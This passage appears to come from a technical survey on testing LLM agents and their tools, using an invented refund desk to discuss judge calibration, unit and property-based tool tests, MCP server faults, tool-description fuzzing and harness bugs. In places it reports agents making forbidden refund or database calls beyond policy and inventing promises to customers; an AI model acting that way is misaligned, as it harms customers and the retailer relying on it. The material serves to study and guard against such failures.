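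Judges agree with people much more on narrow questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge decided whether runs by Claude Opus 4.8 met specific criteria, and it matched a human on 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as they differed from the human. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement on whether a coding agent had read certain files or used too many resources. Its judges struggled to decide whether the agent had followed all its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

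### Calibrating a judge before use

Planted faults can show that a judge misses a particular kind of fault, and varying its input can help explain why, but neither can show how many of an agent's own faults the judge will miss. Human labels can help estimate that, within the limits of how well people recognise faults. A developer who wants a judge for the refund desk therefore needs human labels as well as these tests.

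*Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a sensible order for working with human labels. First, two people label the same sample independently, which tests whether the instructions are clear enough for anyone to apply. The researchers then compare the judge's labels with theirs, and once the agreement is good enough, they stop changing the prompt, the format of the evidence and the labels. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They used exactly the information that the judge had, because otherwise a disagreement might only mean that one side had seen more.

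Hiding the judge's verdicts matters because they can sway human annotators. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators their judge's reasoning, the annotators reversed 16.6% of their decisions about success, nearly always from success to failure. Some had missed real faults, but a confident explanation can also persuade people of something false. The developer can record blind labels first and use the judge's reasons afterwards to review disagreements.

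A sample of 100 runs gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with people. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is 79.0% to 92.2%. If 5% of the refund desk's runs are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about five faulty runs, far too few to estimate the judge's recall. The developer would need to add runs that are more likely to be faulty, such as those that led to complaints, and report results for faulty and correct runs separately.

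The correct runs in the sample can then serve as clean parents. The developer plants each fault that matters, adds some harmless edits, and calculates Δ for each type. The developer needs to word invented promises in many different ways, because one sentence greatly affected Mohammadi's result.

If the judge misses a type of fault, Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each aspect of a run and allowing the answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. At the refund desk, one judge could be assigned only to compare the reply with the observations. Mohammadi did not test such a judge, so its value there is unproven. Rules should handle whatever they can. In Ghafouri's experiment, a rule checker caught 71% of the planted faults, a majority of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

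The developer also has to decide whether it is worse to accept a failed run or reject a successful one. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods and accepted a run when at least three called it successful, which gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. A refund desk might prefer the stricter setting if a wrong payment costs more than a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The judge needs to be tested again after any change to the prompt, the model or the software that runs it, as the reply-only judge's 111 changed verdicts show.

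Even a calibrated judge gives a biased success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting it with the error rates from the labelled sample. If the judge passes a share *p* of all runs, a share *a* of the good ones and a share *b* of the faulty ones, the true success rate θ satisfies *p* = θ*a* + (1 − θ)*b*, so

θ = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose the judge passes 62% of runs overall, 95% of the good ones and 40% of the faulty ones. The corrected success rate is (0.62 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 40%. The denominator measures how well the judge separates good runs from faulty ones, and when it is small, small errors in either of those two pass rates have large effects on the result. If the 40% pass rate for faulty runs came from only 50 runs, its 95% interval would be about 28% to 54%, and the corrected success rate could be from 20% to 51%.

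*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and against applying one set of error rates to several models. One agent's writing style may mislead a judge more easily than another's. A developer comparing two versions of the refund agent should therefore have people label runs from both.

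## Testing a tool without the model

A tool's specification states what it should do for each input, so an engineer can test the tool by calling it directly. Ana's order came to EUR 120.00, so `issue_refund` should reject a refund of EUR 120.01. This check takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time if the database starts in the same state. An agent run needs many model calls, may go differently next time, and might never include a refund of that amount.

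Separate tests also keep engineers from blaming the model for a tool's faults. Suppose a tool fails at random on 2% of calls. A run of 20 calls then has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of having no failed calls. If an agent completes 90% of those failure-free runs but cannot recover from a failed call, it succeeds in only 60% of all runs. A developer who saw only that figure might look for a better model. Calling the tool directly 149 times would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

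In *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Winston and Just found such faults in Chameleon, a system in which a language model plans a sequence of tools to answer questions. Its image-captioning tool described some pictures wrongly, and its tools for writing and running Python code had a bug that affected some inputs. Other failures were not visible in the final scores, because Chameleon picked the first option when its tools produced no valid answer to a multiple-choice question. This rule produced 28% of its correct answers.

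### Faults in real tools

Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 faults that developers reported and confirmed in open-source servers. The table gives examples of some of these faults at the refund desk.

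| Fault in real servers | Refund desk equivalent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts invalid input | pays a refund of EUR −5.00 | send invalid amounts |
| Never finishes | `issue_refund` hangs | require an answer within a time limit |
| Reports success after a failure | returns "refund made" without paying | compare the answer with the database |
| Returns stale data | `lookup_order` shows no refund after one has gone through | refund an order, then look it up |
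| Ignores a setting | a EUR 500 limit has no effect | set the limit and exceed it |

Some of these faults produce no error message. One server returned correct results for a path containing `part-of` but an empty result for `part_of`, even though matching content existed. If `get_policy` did this with Ana's product code, the agent could reasonably conclude that the kettle had no refund policy. Agent benchmarks seldom reveal such faults because, as *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) points out, most MCP benchmarks test how well agents use working servers.

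Owotogbe and colleagues chose the projects with the most bug reports, so their counts don't show how common each fault is. They also left out bugs unrelated to MCP, which made up 80 of 100 candidate reports they sampled at random. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found that only 407 of 3,282 bug reports concerned MCP. Most reported bugs in tool servers are therefore ordinary programming mistakes, which conventional tests can catch.

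### A test suite for `issue_refund`

A unit test puts the software in a known state, calls one small part of it and checks the result. In the tests below, order 1042 has a total of EUR 120.00 and no refund yet. Every call starts from a fresh database unless the test is about repeated calls.

| Test | Input or situation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal refund | 108.00 | one payment of EUR 108.00 |
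| Upper boundary | 120.00 | one payment of EUR 120.00 |
| Just above it | 120.01 | rejection |
| Lower boundary | 0.01 | one payment of EUR 0.01 |
| Zero or negative | 0.00; −5.00 | rejection |
| Malformed amount | "108,00"; 108.005; NaN; no amount | rejection, with an error that names the amount |
| Unknown order | order 9999 | rejection |
| Wrong customer | Ben is logged in and the call names Ana's order | rejection |
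| Bank declines | 108.00 | failure reported; a later refund still possible |
| Bank pays, but the database cannot save the refund | 108.00 | result reported as unconfirmed; no further refund until someone has checked |
| Repeated call | 108.00, twice in a row | one payment |
| Simultaneous calls | 108.00, 20 times at once | one payment |

After each rejection, the test must also check that the database holds no payment, because a tool can send the money and then return an error.

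Testing with malformed amounts catches mistakes that are easy to miss in the code. For example, some software, including Python's standard JSON parser, accepts NaN ("not a number") as a number. NaN is never less than, equal to, or greater than any amount, so a tool that rejects amounts "less than or equal to zero" or "greater than the order total" will let it through.

To test the two bank failures, the engineer replaces the bank's service with a test double, a small program that returns whatever response the test needs. The real service would rarely fail at the right moment.

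Mohammadi's tool would fail the wrong-customer test. It receives only an order number and an amount, so it can't check who is making the request. The written procedure leaves that check to the agent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often agents get this wrong. Its software sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against formal rules. In tests on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, it blocked 1,702 calls, of which 268 involved something that did not belong to the customer. To fix the refund tool, the retailer should pass it the customer's identity from the login session. If the model supplied the identity as an argument, it could enter Ana's email address while talking to Ben.

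### Paying only once

Mohammadi's tool rejects a refund on an order that already has one, so it passes the repeated-call test. It could still fail when calls arrive together. If two calls read the database before either writes to it, neither finds an earlier refund, so both issue one. An agent can cause this by requesting the same refund twice in a parallel batch. To prevent it, the database has to check for an earlier refund and reserve the new one in one indivisible operation.

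A lost response is harder to handle. Suppose the tool pays Ana EUR 108.00 and the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent has no record of whether the payment went through, so it tries again. Mohammadi's tool would respond that the order already has a refund. This prevents a second payment, but the agent may treat the refund as one Ana received before she wrote, and escalate her case.

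An idempotency key solves this problem. The key is an identifier that stays the same when the caller repeats a request. If the tool has already handled a request with that key, it returns the original confirmation and doesn't pay again. The test sends the request, discards the response, sends the request again and checks that the tool returns the same confirmation and has made only one payment.

The key becomes essential if the retailer allows several partial refunds on one order. The retailer might owe Ana EUR 10 for a damaged lid and another EUR 10 for a missing filter. Without a key, the tool can't distinguish the second refund from a repeat of the first.

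Sankar and colleagues place the protection against repeated calls outside the tool. Their software records each approved call before the tool runs, and blocks any repeat of a single-use operation while its result is unknown. A person or another program then has to find out what happened. Otherwise, the customer may never receive the money.

### Contract, property-based and stateful tests

A contract test checks the form of the data passed between two programs, including field names, types, units and error formats. The contract for `check_eligibility` might require a field called `eligible` and, if the order qualifies, an `amount` in euros. A contract test would fail if an engineer renamed `amount`, even if the calculation were still correct. It would still pass if the tool returned EUR 118.00 instead of EUR 108.00, because the form would be the same. Taraghi and colleagues recommend testing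 the boundaries between components and checking responses against a contract. For `issue_refund`, those boundaries include the ones with the agent and the bank.

Unit tests cover only the examples that someone thought of. In property-based testing, the engineer states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates hundreds of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. The method became known through QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes published for the programming language Haskell in 2000. Hypothesis is a similar library for Python.

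Let *T*(*x*) be the total of order *x*, and *R*(*x*) the sum of all refunds paid on it. Two properties of `issue_refund` are:

1. After any sequence of calls, *R*(*x*) ≤ *T*(*x*) for every order *x*.
2. If a call returns a rejection, *R*(*x*) is the same after the call as before it, for every order *x*.

Each test of the rejection property needs only one call, with a random order number and amount. The limit on total refunds needs a stateful test, which generates sequences of calls and checks the limit after each call.

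Suppose an engineer changes the tool to allow partial refunds. The engineer removes the rule against a second refund but still compares each amount with the full order total, instead of the amount not yet refunded. Every test of a single call passes. A stateful test soon finds a sequence of refunds that exceeds the order total, and Hypothesis then reduces it to a simpler one, such as a refund of EUR 120.00 followed by one of EUR 0.01.

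A tool that never paid anything would satisfy both properties, just as an agent that did nothing passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks. So the unit test for a normal refund is still necessary.

Language models can write property-based tests, but people need to check the results. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), a coding agent reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties, runs the tests and reports apparent bugs. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), the agent's developers reviewed 50 of its reports and judged 28 to be real bugs. Properties inferred from code may also repeat the code's mistakes. The properties of a refund tool should come from the retailer's rules, since no one can tell from the code whether the retailer wants to allow partial refunds.

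### Should the tool refuse an unapproved refund?

If `issue_refund` ran the eligibility check itself instead of leaving it to the agent, Run E's overpayment would be impossible, and unit tests could cover the risk of a skipped check. One test could check that the tool rejects a refund on an order whose window has closed. Another could check that it rejects a request for EUR 120.00 on Ana's order, for which the authorised amount is EUR 108.00.

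Alternatively, `check_eligibility` could return an approval code that `issue_refund` requires. This would protect the money and also force the agent to follow the procedure. The code must apply to only one order and one amount, expire, and work only once, and each of these conditions needs a test. Running the check inside the payment tool is simpler, but a code makes more sense when the approval comes from a person or the check is slow.

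For their experiments with LEANGUARD, Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the 43 tools that agents use in τ²-bench's three domains. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database when the rules were not enforced, and none when LEANGUARD enforced them.

| | No enforcement | Blocked without a reason | Blocked with a reason and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
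| Runs with a violation, according to a judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Blocking calls slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, but Sankar and colleagues found no significant drop when the agent received a reason for the block. They ran each task only once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. Two of their rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 164 of the blocked calls broke only those two.

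Enforcement can also raise the success rate. *NOMOS* (2026) cites an experiment in which four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A forbidden change to the database makes a run fail the state check, so blocking it can turn a failure into a success.

The judge still found violations in about 6% of runs with enforcement. Some of these may be the judge's errors, but the rules also covered only part of the policy. A payment tool can read an order's date and price, but it can't check whether the agent described the policy correctly to the customer. It also can't verify that the customer agreed to the refund unless the agreement reaches it through a channel the model doesn't control.

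Building the rule into the tool also has practical drawbacks. Staff may use the same payment service for goodwill refunds that the normal policy doesn't allow, so they would need a separate permission. The retailer would have the rule in two places, the code and the agent's instructions, and someone might update only one.

One reason to put a rule in the tool is that the tool may be the only place every request passes through. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found that 152 of 157 agent projects had several routes to similar actions, so a control on one route might not cover the others. They recommend attaching controls to the action or asset that needs protection. For the refund desk, the eligibility rule would therefore go in the payment tool, because the tool can read the data the rule needs and a mistake there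 costs money.

An evaluator still has to look at the refused attempts. An agent that tries ten forbidden refunds, all of them rejected, leaves the database in the right state but has not learned the procedure. *PolicyGuard* (2026) compares two kinds of guard. With one, a refusal appears in the trace as a tool result. The other deletes the model's message containing the forbidden call, so an evaluator who counts violations in the trace will miss the attempt unless a separate log records it.

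### Tools whose answers change

Some tools give different answers to the same request. `check_eligibility` depends on the date, so a test that expects Ana's order to qualify will start failing once her 30-day window closes. To prevent this, the engineer gives the tool a fixed date in each test, and tests both the last day of the window and the day after it.

Search engines and live websites are harder to control because other people change them. Engineers can test against the live service or replace it in several ways.

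| Method | What answers the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live test | the real service | answers may change between tests |
| Recorded responses | answers saved from earlier requests | no answer to a new request |
| Fixed snapshot | the real search code and a saved copy of the data | misses later changes to the data |
| Mock server | a program with prepared answers | may not behave like the real service |

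Recorded responses work well for testing the tool's own code, because the engineer chooses the requests. They work less well for testing an agent, which may search for "kettle returns" when the only recorded response is for "kettle refund policy". Both searches can be run against a fixed snapshot of the data.

Benchmark designers also have to choose between live and mock servers. *MCP-Bench* (2025) connects agents to 28 live servers with 250 tools, which makes the tasks realistic. But if a server changes between two agents' tests, the change may account for the difference in their scores. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) uses a mock server because its experiment varies the design of the tools and has to keep everything else constant.

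Every replacement can become outdated. If a shipping company adds a new delivery status, a tool that passes its tests on last year's responses may fail on today's. When Winston and Just examined 30 tool calls written by Gorilla, a model trained to choose machine-learning tools, they found that two of the tools were no longer available. They recommend testing continuously, since a tool's behaviour, documentation and availability can change.

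An engineer can run fast tests on recorded responses after every code change, and a few live tests each night. The live tests should check for results that ought to stay the same, such as a response having the expected fields or a search for a well-known page finding it. If a live test fails while the recorded tests pass, the outside service has probably changed, and the engineer needs to update the tool, the recordings or both.

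It can be hard to tell a real change in a tool from normal variation in its answers. *ProbeID* (2026), which deals with tools that change after a developer has adopted them, cites a method from Twitter called Diffy. Diffy sends the same requests to a new version of a service and to two copies of the old one. Differences between the two old copies show how much the answers vary even when the version is the same. This works only for an engineer who can run both versions, which is rarely possible with another company's search engine.

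### Correct tools and failed runs

A tool can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing if the specification behind those tests is wrong. If an engineer thinks the 30-day window starts on the delivery date, but the policy counts from the purchase date, `check_eligibility` and its tests will contain the same mistake. Someone who knows the policy should therefore supply some of the test cases.

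Two tools can also fail together even when each meets its own specification. Suppose `check_eligibility` returns amounts in euros and a new version of `issue_refund` expects cents. The agent copies the authorised amount, 108, from one to the other, and Ana receives EUR 1.08. `issue_refund` accepts the amount because it is positive and below the order total. An integration test, which runs several components together, would catch this.

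Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests in a pyramid, with many unit tests at the bottom, fewer integration tests above them and a few tests of the whole agent at the top. Each level runs only if the one below it has passed, so developers don't pay for agent runs while a tool is broken. They also warn against replacing too many components with test doubles. If the engineer replaced both refund tools, the test wouldn't show whether the real ones use the same currency unit.

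Tool tests also don't show how the model will use the tools. In Winston and Just's sample, Gorilla chose a suitable tool in all 30 cases, and 28 of the tools were still available. Yet only four of its 30 code examples completed the task, even after minor repairs. Gorilla was trained only on the tool call, not the surrounding code, so this is a harsh test of the model, but it shows that working tools don't guarantee a completed task. At the refund desk, the agent could invent a promise and send it to Ana even if the `reply` tool works correctly.

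A trace can help an engineer connect a failed run to a particular tool. The engineer restores the database to its state before a suspicious call, repeats the call with the same arguments and compares the result with the specification. If Ana's order has a 10% fee and `check_eligibility` authorises EUR 120.00, the tool is at fault. If it authorises EUR 108.00, and the trace shows that the agent received that figure but still paid EUR 120.00, the engineer can stop investigating the eligibility tool. A correct result doesn't always rule out a fault in the tool, because a fault that occurs on 2% of calls usually won't reappear when the call is repeated once.

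### What developers test

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with such frameworks. They randomly sampled 377 and 382 test functions and recorded which part of the agent each one tested.

| Part tested | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar components | 30% | 39% |
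| Language model | 5% | 5% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the share for tools and workflows as over 70%, but that can't be right for frameworks, where the four most-tested kinds of component together account for 65%. The application figures represent fewer projects than the total of 439 suggests, because ten projects contain about 70% of all the test functions and the researchers sampled each project in proportion to its size.

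Hasan and colleagues argue that developers concentrate on the parts they can control and check. Ordinary unit tests run in milliseconds, whereas checking a model's answer with a judge is slower and costs money. The researchers are concerned about the lack of tests for prompts, because a provider can update a model without notice, which may break a prompt that used to work.

However, their method probably understates how much developers test the model, because they counted test functions in files whose names begin with `test_`, and many developers keep evaluations of the whole agent elsewhere. Dai and colleagues also looked for evaluation scripts and benchmarks, and found these or similar material in 78 of 157 projects (50%). Of the same projects, 87% had conventional tests, 61% had tests related to security or safety, and only 5% had tests in which someone deliberately tries to mislead the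 agent.

These figures show only that such tests exist. A project with one test for a date parser counts as having conventional tests, even if nobody has tested its payment tool. Dai and colleagues found few tests of failures that develop over several tool calls, such as a lost confirmation followed by a second payment. Property-based testing was not among the ten testing patterns that Hasan and colleagues identified. But tests of how code handles errors and bad input made up 27% of the framework sample and 23% of the application sample, compared with 8% in an earlier study of traditional software.

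Dai and colleagues recommend that every powerful action have a test that fails if someone removes its safeguard. If the retailer builds the eligibility rule into `issue_refund`, an engineer can check the test suite by deleting the rule from a copy of the code and confirming that at least one test fails, much as Rehan did for prompts.

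## Testing tool descriptions and the code around the model

A tool can pass every unit test and still fail when an agent uses it. An engineer testing `issue_refund` can read its code, but the model that calls the tool has only its name, description and argument schema. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as these three things plus its implementation. The harness, the code around the model, can also cause failures by mishandling the model's call or the tool's result.

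### An amount without a unit

The earlier mix-up between euros and cents can also come from a tool's description. Suppose `issue_refund` takes an amount in cents, but its description reads only "Refunds an order" and the argument is called `amount`. The unit tests pass because the engineer who wrote them knew the unit, but the model may well send 108, and Ana would again receive EUR 1.08. If the tool took euros instead and the model sent 10800, the mistake would be easier to notice because the tool would reject an amount above the order total.

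| | Ambiguous version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Refunds an order. | Pays a refund immediately. Call only after `check_eligibility` has approved the same order. |
| Argument name | `amount` | `amount_cents` |
| Argument description | Amount to refund | Whole number of euro cents; EUR 108.00 is 10800 |
| Return value | (none given) | "made", "rejected" or "unconfirmed"; do not repeat an unconfirmed refund |

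To test the wording, the engineer replaces the payment tool with a test double that records the arguments and pays nothing. The engineer gives the model Ana's trace up to the eligibility check and records its next call. Repeating this 50 times with each version of the wording shows how often the model sends 10800. Since everything else stays the same, a clear difference must come from the wording. Another model may respond differently to the same text, so the engineer should repeat the test when the model changes.

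### ToolFuzz

This test works only if someone already suspects the unit. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such gaps. It builds on fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of random or partly random inputs to make it fail. Several hours of ordinary fuzzing with a well-known fuzzer produced no input that resembled a realistic agent request.

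ToolFuzz looks for two kinds of error. A runtime error occurs when a user's request leads the agent to make a call that the tool cannot process:

1. A fuzzer examines the tool's code for the formats it expects, generates arguments and runs the tool on them without an agent.
2. For each argument that causes an error, a language model checks whether the description permits it. If the model refuses to make the call, ToolFuzz discards the argument.
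3. A model writes a user request that contains the argument.
4. An agent receives the request. ToolFuzz reports an error only if the tool fails again.

One map-search tool rejected queries of 100 characters or more, a limit missing from its description. ToolFuzz found this with a request that listed about a dozen postal addresses, which few users would type.

A correctness error occurs when the tool runs but the agent gives a wrong answer. ToolFuzz has no list of right answers, so it compares how the agent handles requests that mean the same thing. A model writes a template such as "Find [venue] in [city]" and fills it with synonyms. ToolFuzz then checks whether the agent sent the same arguments each time, whether the tool returned the same results, and whether the agent's answer resembles one that a model considers plausible. It reports an error only if all three checks fail. With the map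 tool, "grocery store near San Jose" returned nothing, while "supermarket near San Jose, USA" returned ten shops.

Milev and colleagues tested 32 public tools from LangChain and 35 that they wrote themselves, of which 33 were for runtime errors and two for correctness errors. They compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods in which a model wrote test requests directly.

| Method | Requests tried for runtime errors | Distinct runtime errors | Requests flagged for wrong answers | Flags that were right |
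|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the description | 28,824 | 38 | 124 | 11 (9%) |
| Model reads the description and code | 20,440 | 42 | 178 | 15 (8%) |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 1,156 | 622 (54%) |

ToolFuzz was far more efficient at finding runtime errors than the simpler methods, though it found about as many distinct ones. Its advantage was much larger for wrong answers. But 46% of its reports were false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a low false positive rate. The 622 correct reports are also counted by request, and many requests can expose the same gap in a tool description.

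One of those gaps was in a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. Asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent added "2020" to its search terms and got a paper from September 2024. PubMed has a syntax for dates, but the tool's description didn't include it. When the researchers added the syntax to the description, the agent used it and found a paper from November 2020.

Milev and colleagues also had a model rewrite tool descriptions using the failing requests. With LangChain's file-management tools, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed 22.2% of tasks before the rewrite and 33.4% after it. The agent completed 31.9% when a model rewrote the descriptions from only the old text and the source code, so most of the gain didn't depend on the failing requests. Those requests helped more with a tool for running terminal commands, where the success rate rose from 21.5% to 30.4%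 with them and to 25.4% with the best rewrite that didn't use them.

ToolFuzz could easily miss the error in Ana's refund. If the model sends 108 no matter how the customer words the request, the arguments and results all agree. Two of the three checks then pass, and ToolFuzz reports nothing. To catch a consistent mistake, a test needs an independent source for the right answer, such as the retailer's database.

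### ToolSmith

*ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that includes such a check. The system writes new tools for companies and tests each one through an agent. It starts from a specification of the company's programming interface and a statement of what the tool should do. A model writes the tool's code and description, then test requests with placeholders such as a user ID. ToolSmith fills the placeholders with real values from the company's system, because invented IDs would mostly return "no results".

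An agent then receives each request and has to use the tool. If the tool only reads data, ToolSmith checks that the result has the right form and fits the request. If the tool changes something, ToolSmith also queries the system to see whether the change took place. When a test fails, ToolSmith sends a diagnosis back to the model, which rewrites the tool.

For a request to refund EUR 108.00, this last query would find a payment of EUR 1.08, and the tool would fail the test. However, ToolSmith bases the wording of its requests on the tool's own description, so a mistake in the description can carry over into the tests. If the description wrongly allowed refunds after 60 days, the tests might expect them too. The paper is a short proposal with no benchmark results, so the design is more useful as a model for a test procedure than as evidence that the procedure works.

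### Descriptions on public servers

Unclear descriptions are a bigger risk when outside developers write the tools, as they often do with MCP. The MCP client, which is part of the harness, passes each server's list of tools to the model and sends the model's calls to the right server.

Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 public MCP servers and had GPT-4o-mini compare their tool descriptions with the code. It flagged 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it didn't describe the return value, and 773 in which it left out a side effect. Some of these may be GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. The most common problem, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name that other tools also used, such as `read_file`. A shared name matters only if an agent has access to more than one of the tools that use it.

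Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, studied a smaller set of 856 tools on 103 servers. According to MCP Playground Online's guide to the paper, *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Filling out the descriptions raised task success by a median of only 5.85 percentage points, so "broken" is too strong a word. Longer text also has drawbacks. Some developers quoted in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reported that MCP tools failed because their descriptions were too long, and that MCP instructions took up 40% of a prompt of about 11,700 tokens.

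A test of a tool description should measure whether the agent completes its task, because being chosen often is a poor sign of quality. When Wang and colleagues offered GPT-4o-mini several servers that did the same thing, it chose the one with the best-written description 72% of the time, while an even split would have been 20%. But in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that some edits to a description can sharply increase a tool's use when it competes with alternatives, which a seller could exploit without improving the tool.

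The server's configuration may also be at fault. Taraghi and colleagues found that the most common MCP-specific faults were in the settings of the server, its tools and its connection to the host application. A wrong setting can keep a tool off the model's list even if the tool passes all its own tests. A simple test of the whole connection is to start the client, request the list and compare it with the expected tools.

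### How results reach the model

A result can change after it leaves the tool. An MCP result may contain text, structured data in a separate field and an error flag, and the harness has to fit these into the format that the model's provider accepts. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 prepared results through frameworks from OpenAI, LangChain, Google and Microsoft, and recorded the output at each observable point. In 13 cases, at least one framework kept a required distinction that another lost, and Google's framework kept all of them.

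Two of the 13 cases involved the error flag. OpenAI's framework kept it for the application but left it out of the message to the model, and Microsoft's dropped it from the final request to the provider. A model can often recognise an error from the text alone. But if a failed refund returned only "order 1042, EUR 108.00" and an error flag, a model that didn't receive the flag could easily tell Ana that her money was on its way.

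In another test, the structured data contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". With default settings, a program reading the text that OpenAI's or LangChain's framework passed on would get "allow". An optional OpenAI setting changed this to "deny", while LangChain's option passed on both. A well-written server would not return contradictory values, and Patodiya tested no models, so her results do not show how often such losses lead to wrong actions. Some of the other differences were harmless for many uses, such as an added empty optional field.

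Checking that messages follow the protocol does not catch these changes. Patodiya planted 36 changes of meaning, and such a check detected none of them because every altered message was still valid. For the refund desk, an engineer could have a fake tool return a rejection and then inspect the exact request that the harness sends to the model's provider. This test needs no model and can run whenever someone updates the framework.

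### When the harness mishandles the model's output

Faults also occur when the model does something that the harness mishandles. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 255 such bugs in reports from four projects: the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. Unexpected tool arguments triggered 62 of them.

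In one CrewAI bug, the model called a tool for asking a colleague a question but left out the colleague's name. The harness filled in an empty value and ran the tool anyway, and the user received a raw Python error. A similar fault at the refund desk could be costly. If the harness replaced a missing refund amount with the order total, Ana would get EUR 120.00.

The harness can also mishandle valid arguments from the model. In Gemini-CLI, a model wrote a commit message (a note describing a code change) that contained backticks. The harness passed the message through a command shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, and that text disappeared. An engineer can test for this bug without a model by giving the harness a scripted response with the same message and checking that the message arrives unchanged.

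How the harness responds to a bad argument largely determines what the user notices. In LangChain, 11 of the 12 bugs with this trigger ended in a crash. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so it could retry, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. A score for the whole agent would count all of these as failures without showing that they all began with a bad argument.

Silent errors were the most common symptom overall, with 108 cases. In one, Codex had edited several files when its harness summarized the conversation to save space. The summary left out the edits, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started. At the refund desk, a summary that omitted the payment confirmation could lead the agent to request a second refund. In the trace, this mistake would look like carelessness by the model unless the evaluator could see the exact text the model received after the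 summary.

### How thoroughly developers test this code

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers test the parts of a harness that depend on a model's output. At the refund desk, these would include the code that extracts the amount from a tool call, but not the code that loads a password at start-up. They traced these dependencies through ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, OpenHands and Browser Use.

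They used two kinds of measure. Line coverage is the share of lines that run during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of the code's decisions that the tests reach. Neither shows whether a test would notice a wrong result. Mutation testing does, by making small changes to the code and running the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If a test that passed on the original fails on the mutant, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is

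mutation score = (mutants killed) / (all mutants).

Suppose the harness refuses any refund for which `amount > 500`. Tests with refunds of EUR 108 and EUR 600 run every line and reach both outcomes, so coverage is 100%. A mutation tool changes the condition to `amount >= 500`, which also refuses a refund of exactly EUR 500. Both tests still pass on this altered version, called a mutant, so the engineer can see that a test at the limit is missing. Owotogbe and colleagues note that earlier research under controlled conditions found that test suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults.

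On average, the existing tests covered 44% of the lines that depend on the model and killed 34% of the mutants there. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the change.

Mutation scores varied widely between projects. Kimi Code, a coding agent, scored 71%, while two research agents, RD-Agent and GPT Researcher, scored below 5%. Without those two, the average would be 41%. The model-dependent code had lower average line coverage than the projects as a whole (44% vs. 49%) but higher average branch coverage (41% vs. 37%).

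Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decisions in this code. The tests reached every outcome for 38% of the decisions about tool actions, but for only 18% of those about recovering from errors. A tool's schema shows which inputs to try, whereas a test of error recovery may need a particular history of calls and results. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable fake models, scripted responses and local servers that made such situations easier to set up.

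### HarnessTester

The same researchers built HarnessTester, which looks for untested code that depends on model output and prompts a language model to write tests that would run it. A made-up input may break rules that the rest of the harness relies on, such as the rule that each tool result carries the identifier of the call that produced it. HarnessTester therefore instructs the model to follow these rules, which Xiong and colleagues call contracts. The model can also look up the definitions of the objects it needs to construct.

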